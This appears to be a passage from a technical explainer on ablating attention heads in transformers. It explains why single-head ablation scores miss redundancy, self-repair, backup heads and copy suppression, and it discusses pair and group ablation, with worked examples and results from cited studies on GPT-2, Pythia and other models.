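$$\Delta_{\text{set}} \approx \sum_h \Delta_h + \sum_{g<h} \mathbb{E}\big[a_g^\top H\, a_h\big]$$

The second sum has one term for each pair of heads. A term is positive if the two outputs push the prediction in the same direction and negative if they oppose each other. A layer of 16 heads has 120 of these terms, and ablating one head at a time measures none of them.

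To see how much the pairs can matter, suppose $n$ heads all have the same score $\Delta$, and let $r$ be the average overlap between two heads' outputs, on a scale where 1 means identical. The formula becomes

$$\Delta_{\text{set}} \approx n\Delta\,\big[1 + (n-1)\,r\big]$$

If each of a layer's 16 heads scores 0.02 nats, ablating the whole layer raises the loss by 0.32 nats when the heads' outputs don't overlap, 2.72 when $r$ is 0.5, and only 0.08 when $r$ is −0.05. The single-head scores are the same in all three cases. The formula is only a rough guide for changes this large. Several heads may write similar constant vectors, which can add to the overlap, so a layer can look far more important under zero ablation than under mean ablation even when no single head does.

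*Marginals Before Conditionals* probably contains a more extreme case. On the plateau, the model already narrows the answer to the string's $K$ targets, so its heads must be carrying information about the string to the position where it answers. If the sweep before the drop comes from this plateau, removing any one head raises the loss by at most 0.022 nats, even though removing all of them would stop any information about the string from reaching that position.

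*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found that ablating any one second-layer head in a two-layer model lowered accuracy by at most 1%. With every second-layer head ablated except the strongest, the model still reached 98% accuracy. It also reached about 98% with only the strongest head ablated. The task requires induction, which a single layer of ordinary heads can't do, so ablating the whole second layer should destroy this ability, even though each head's individual score shows little effect.

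A layer's total can instead overstate its effect when its heads oppose one another. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) ablated all 448 heads of a larger model, 16 per layer, to find which ones support a shortcut that relies on names. Layer 15 ranks first when the positive effects of single heads are summed. Layer 12 ranks first when whole layers are ablated, with the shortcut rate falling from 66.9% to 54.7%. Layer 16 is among the top five by summed positive effects, but ablating all of it lowers the rate by less than five points. It also has some of the largest negative effects, so its heads' effects may cancel out. The two rankings use different measures, which could explain some of the mismatch.

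The heads with the highest individual scores don't necessarily form the best combination. When Rai and Ganguly kept only their top six heads and zeroed the other ten, the jet classifier had an AUC of 0.953, compared with 0.979 intact. Eight of 200 random sets of six did at least as well. Adding L1H3 as the fifth head raised the AUC from 0.909 to 0.947, a larger gain than from any of the three heads added just before it, so its contribution depended on which heads were already there.

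Measuring whole-layer ablation directly takes only one run per layer, which for GPT-2 small adds 12 runs to the 144 in the sweep.

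## Why can a head that matters score near zero or below it?

The single-head scores in a layer can add up to far less than the cost of removing the whole layer, so some low-scoring heads must contribute to the predictions. A score near zero, or below it, has four common explanations:

- The head has little to do on the chosen text.
- Another head does the same work, and the model needs only one of them.
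- Later components change their outputs and make up for the missing head, which researchers call self-repair.
- The head makes predictions worse on the chosen text, though it may improve them elsewhere.

A sweep gives one number per head, which isn't enough to tell these apart.

### Heads with little to do on the chosen text

A head that links the two halves of a year will score low on text with few dates. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that heads tend to have large direct effects on only a small share of tokens, so they measured each head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Scoring those tokens separately keeps a rare effect from being averaged away. This doesn't help with a previous-token head, whose direct effect may be close to zero on every token.

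The same heads can look idle, harmful or useful depending on the text. The task in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* is to recall a codeword from earlier in the prompt ("The secret code is ..."). The four control heads described earlier barely affect accuracy on this task but help the model predict general text. On harder prompts, with longer gaps and distracting tokens, zeroing them raises accuracy from 22.1% to 34.0%. That gain depends on the stage of training, and at step 800, when the intact model gets 93.9% of the hard prompts right, zeroing these heads makes almost no difference.

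### Heads that share the same work

The model relies mostly on four other heads in that layer for the codeword task. At step 4,000 of training, the drops in accuracy from zeroing each head alone add up to 0.366, but zeroing all four together lowers accuracy by 0.692, from 0.843 to 0.151. At step 10,000, zeroing all four lowers accuracy from 0.995 to 0.173.

The heads also behave alike. When the model has to produce the codeword, each of the four puts between 14% and 27% of its attention on the codeword's first appearance, while no other head in the layer puts more than about 6% there. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* concludes that the heads are redundant and that the full effect requires removing all four. Redundancy is plausible, although some of the gap may come from using accuracy, which doesn't fall until the top prediction changes, even if the probability of the right answer has dropped. The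 published results don't include removing pairs or triples, so they don't show that all four must be removed. Removing only L0H14 and L0H15, which have the largest individual effects, might produce nearly the full effect.

Heads with the same function don't always cover for one another. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* also tests a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters on induction, where the intact model gets 16.1% of predictions right. Zeroing any one of three induction heads lowers accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Zeroing all three along with three previous-token heads lowers it by about 15 points, no more than the three individual losses combined.

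Redundancy was one of the earliest findings from head ablation. Michel and colleagues showed that most heads could be removed individually, and they also examined greedy pruning, which removes heads one after another. Single-head scores can't replace that step, because if either of two heads can do a job, both can score near zero even though the model needs one of them.

The contrast between single heads and groups is sharper for induction in GPT-2 small. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used weights alone to work out which heads write in directions that other heads read, then divided the heads into communities. One community of 30 heads contains all five of the model's strongest induction heads, as judged by where they attend. To measure copying, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The average loss was 12.61 nats on the first copy and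 0.21 on the second, a gain of 12.40 nats from copying. Wang then replaced heads with their means and recorded how much of the gain disappeared:

| Heads ablated in GPT-2 small | Number | Share of the copying gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head L4H11 | 1 | 1.9% |
| The 24 other non-induction heads in the community | 24 | 13.5% |
| L4H11 and those 24 together | 25 | 72.9% |
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% |
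| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% |

L4H11 has the strongest weight-based connection to the keys of all five induction heads, but removing it has little effect. Removing the other 24 heads without it also has little effect, whereas removing random sets of 24 heads reduces the gain by up to 36.1%. Removing L4H11 and the 24 together eliminates almost three quarters of the gain. Most likely some of the 24 can supply what L4H11 normally supplies, although the experiment doesn't identify which. The opposite pattern appears between those 25 heads and the five induction heads. The losses from removing each group separately add up to 133.7%, more than the loss from removing the whole community, as happens when heads work in sequence and copying needs every step.

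Across six models, ablating the five strongest induction heads destroys between 3.6% and 63.7% of the copying gain:

| Model | Five induction heads | Community without them | Whole community | Random set of the community's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 23.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 6.9% |
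| Pythia-2.8B | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | 63.5% |

A loss above 100% means that the second copy became harder to predict than the first. Wang reports the highest figure, which comes from GPT-Neo, as a caveat rather than as evidence. Ablating random sets of 32 heads destroys 63.5% of GPT-Neo's gain, or 97.1% when the sets match the community layer by layer, so almost any damage seems to stop this model from copying. Without GPT-Neo, the highest figure is 60.8%.

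Wang attributes the low figures for GPT-2 medium and large to compensation. The number of heads may also explain part of the difference. Five heads are 3.5% of the heads in GPT-2 small but only 0.7% of those in GPT-2 large, and a larger model can have more than five induction heads. Ablating the five in GPT-2 medium still raises the loss on the second copy from 0.20 to 0.62 nats.

### Later components that make up for a missing head

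Two heads can make each other look unimportant even if neither responds when the other is ablated. To see how this differs from self-repair, suppose the vocabulary has 50 tokens and every logit is 0 except the right token's. In one model, two heads each add 6 to that logit. In another, a main head adds 6, and a backup head adds 5 if the main head is ablated and nothing otherwise.

| Heads removed | Fall in the right token's logit | Rise in loss (nats) |
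|---|---|---|
| Either of the two equal heads | 6 | 0.11 |
| Both equal heads | 12 | 3.91 |
| Main head | 1 | 0.17 |
| Backup head | 0 | 0 |
| Main and backup heads | 6 | 3.80 |

Removing one of the equal heads lowers the logit by the head's full direct effect, but the loss barely rises because the remaining logit of 6 still gives the right token a probability of 89%. Removing the main head lowers the logit by only 1, although its direct effect is 6. The two scores in nats are similar, but comparing each fall in the logit with the head's direct effect shows which model contains a backup.

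Rushing and Nanda define self-repair by this comparison:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

For the main head it is $-1 - (-6) = 5$.

The best-known backup heads are in GPT-2 small's circuit for the indirect-object task. Name mover heads attend to the right name and copy it to the output. Wang and colleagues found that when they knocked these heads out, others that don't normally copy the name began to do so. A single-head sweep is poor at finding such backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the 141 heads other than the three main name movers by the effect of ablating each one. In the intact model, a known backup outranked a randomly chosen other head about 60% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. When the ranking instead used how much each head's effect grew after the removal of the name movers, that figure rose to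 94%. (The paper describes the backups as near the bottom of the first ranking, but a figure of 60% would put them slightly above the middle on average.)

Whole layers can compensate too. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one attention layer at a time while a model recalled facts, and found that another attention layer often compensated for part of the damage. They also found that late MLPs push down the logit of the model's most likely token. If an ablation makes that token less likely, the MLPs may push it down less, which offsets some of the damage.

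Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair on general text by resample-ablating single heads in several model families, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B. Ablating many of the heads in later layers lowered the right token's logit by less than the heads' direct effects, but the compensation was rarely complete. It also varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes later components did almost nothing, and sometimes they overcorrected, so that the right token's logit rose. For L20H14 in Pythia-410M, the direct effect on a token was a poor predictor of how much its logit would change. An average over the whole text can therefore combine tokens where ablating a head badly hurts the prediction with tokens where it helps.

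An ablation can also do *more* damage than the direct effect predicts, because later components needed the head's output. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage but don't study it. It may well be concentrated in early layers, since an early head feeds more components, though they don't claim this. Breakage and repair can also occur together, so a score near zero could mean that they roughly cancel rather than that later components don't depend on the head.

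Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that induction and previous-token heads didn't seem to be repaired. The small effect of ablating five induction heads in GPT-2 medium doesn't necessarily contradict this, because other heads could have been writing the same prediction all along, like the equal pair in the example. The smallest models also have little room for repair. In a two-layer attention-only model, only the final normalization comes after an induction head in the second layer.

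### Is self-repair a mechanism or a product of the ablation?

Part of it is a product of the ablation. Removing a head usually makes the final residual stream shorter, so the final normalization scales up what is left. Suppose the right token's logit is 10 and the head's direct effect is 0.5. If everything else grows by 2%, the logit falls by only about 0.3, and if everything else grows by 6%, the logit rises slightly. No later head or MLP has responded. (The loss may not fall, because rescaling changes the other logits as well.)

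Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, across many layers. They treat the figure as a rough indication. It covers only the 2% of tokens where each head has its largest direct effect. They also capped each token's share at 0% and 100% because a few extreme values would otherwise dominate the average. The 30% is a share of the direct effect, not of the total repair.

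The rescaling also depends on the kind of ablation. For L11H2 in Pythia-160M, it amplified the remaining logits on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation. But for one last-layer head in GPT-2 small, the methods changed the scale by similar amounts. Rushing and Nanda recommend either freezing the normalization or avoiding zero ablation.

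Rescaling can't explain why particular heads change where they attend. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) traced this change in GPT-2 small's name task in *Copy Suppression*. Backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers are already copying it, so when the name movers are removed, the backups attend to the name more and copy it. They found signs of this link in both the weights and the ablated runs. In Rushing and Nanda's account, the name movers may write a signal that the task is done, and a later head does the task when that signal is missing. They found that backup heads also copy names in some ordinary text, so these heads do more than replace missing ones.

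Later components can also compensate for a head's removal by no longer cancelling part of its effect. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting $0.7x$. The head's direct effect is $x$, but removing it lowers the logit by only $0.3x$, because the subtraction disappears too. Rushing and Nanda found individual neurons that behave this way in the last MLP layer. In Llama 7B, the neuron that compensated most for L30H8 often offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect. The neurons responsible differ from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

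*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) extends this explanation, arguing that what looks like repair is opposition already present in the intact model. On the name task, all seven heads that fit its proposed rule provide this kind of opposition. Under this account, the later components have a real effect, but they aren't responding to damage.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measures these sources in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. Ablating ten heads that retrieve information from the prompt produced 0.97 logits of repair. Heads that suppressed the answer less after the ablation contributed 0.32, and the combined response of the remaining heads and MLPs contributed 0.51. That leaves about 0.14 for the final normalization. The paper also found repair in Pythia-410M after rounding the retrieval heads' weights to 4-bit precision, so repair isn't limited to zeroing. But the rounding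 was deliberately crude and, like zeroing, could have produced unusual activations.

McGrath and colleagues found compensation in models trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it, though it may give models a reason to learn backups. The evidence fits better with compensation as a side effect of how later components normally work. They suppress tokens that are already likely, or do a job only if it still needs doing. A head's low ablation score can therefore accurately measure the effect of removing the head but still be misleading about what the head does in the intact model.

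### Heads that work against the right answer

On the name task, a few heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the right name. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they help the model hedge, so that it pays a smaller penalty when it is wrong. One of them, L10H7, lowers the loss on general text. McDougall and colleagues explain how, using the phrase "All's fair in love and":

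1. Earlier components predict "love", a word that has already appeared.
2. L10H7 detects that prediction and attends back to "love".
3. It writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which makes other words, such as "war", more probable.

In copy suppression, a head makes the model less likely to repeat an earlier word. Language models tend to overestimate how often words repeat, and the head corrects some of that error. On the name task, the right answer is a repeated word, so this correction makes the prediction worse, though not by enough to change it.

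A head's score can change sign between general text and a narrow task, as in this invented example. Without the head, the model gives a copied token a probability of 90%. The head cuts this to 60%, and one other token gets the rest. The copied token is right 60% of the time on general text and always right on the narrow task.

| Text | Loss with the head | Loss without it | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|---|
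| General text | 0.67 | 0.98 | +0.31 |
| Narrow task | 0.51 | 0.11 | −0.41 |

The head does the same thing in both rows. Its score would be zero on text where the copied token was right about 77% of the time, even though the head would still change every prediction.

McDougall and colleagues tested how much of L10H7's behavior copy suppression explains. They mean-ablated the head's direct effect on general text, then did so again but kept only the parts that fit copy suppression. This made the change in the model's predictions 76.9% smaller. They also sampled from the 5% of predictions where the head had the greatest effect, which accounted for half of its reduction in loss. Copy suppression explained 80% of that sample. They don't explain exactly when the head suppresses a token or by how much.

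This explanation may also apply to the heads mentioned earlier that attend like induction heads but lower the logit of the token they attend to. Across several model families, heads that suppressed the correct name on the name task also tended to suppress the correct token in repeated random sequences. A researcher who used only one of these tests might mistake a general behaviour for a specialised role.

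Copy suppression is also a source of self-repair. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers, two suppressing heads, L10H7 and L11H10, had less to suppress. This weaker suppression accounted for 39% of the repair by later components. Backup heads instead contributed by attending more to the correct name and raising its logit.

A head can score below zero because it suppresses the right answer, but overcorrection by later components or rescaling can also make the score negative. The head's direct effect on the right token's logit helps to distinguish suppression from the other two causes. If the head directly raises that logit but ablating the head improves the prediction, the improvement must come from how the rest of the model responds.

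### Ablating pairs and groups

Ablating two heads together can uncover work that either one can do alone. For heads $g$ and $h$, the interaction is the extra cost of removing both:

$$I_{gh} = \Delta_{gh} - \Delta_g - \Delta_h$$

The two equal heads in the earlier example have an interaction of about 3.7 nats, and the main and backup heads about 3.6. A large positive interaction therefore reveals both kinds of hidden importance, but telling them apart still requires the comparison with direct effects. The previous-token and induction heads in the earlier worked example form a chain, so removing either one already destroys most of the benefit, and their interaction is about −3.7 nats.

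A model with $n$ heads has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs:

| Model | Single heads | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 8 heads | 16 | 120 | 560 |
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 10,296 | 487,344 |

If the single-head sweep of GPT-2 small takes one minute, testing all the pairs takes more than an hour, which is still practical on short prompts. Testing more pairs also produces more false positives. A test that wrongly flags 5% of pairs would flag about 6 of the 120 but about 515 of the 10,296, so any surprising pair needs a second test on new text.

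Removing heads in pairs can also miss redundancy. If any one of three heads can do a job, removing two of them does little harm, and all three must be removed to see that the job matters. Even 16 heads have 65,535 possible sets, which is too many to test, but testing every set from a short list of heads is easy. For the four codeword heads, this would take 15 runs and show which of them can stand in for which.

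Researchers therefore usually choose groups using other evidence. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* looks for heads whose outputs vary with the text and that attend to the right place, while Wang used connections between weights. *Conditional Co-Ablation* instead removes the heads known to do a job, then sweeps the others. In GPT-2 small, that takes 141 runs once the three name movers are removed, rather than the 10,296 needed to test every pair. But this requires already knowing the main heads, and it finds only their backups.

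Large groups need matched controls because removing enough heads damages almost any ability. Ablating a random set of 184 heads in GPT-2 large destroys about a quarter of the copying gain. Loss on general text is a useful second check. Mean-ablating the whole 30-head community in GPT-2 small raises this loss by 0.51 nats, compared with 0.09 for the five induction heads, so the larger group does more than copy.
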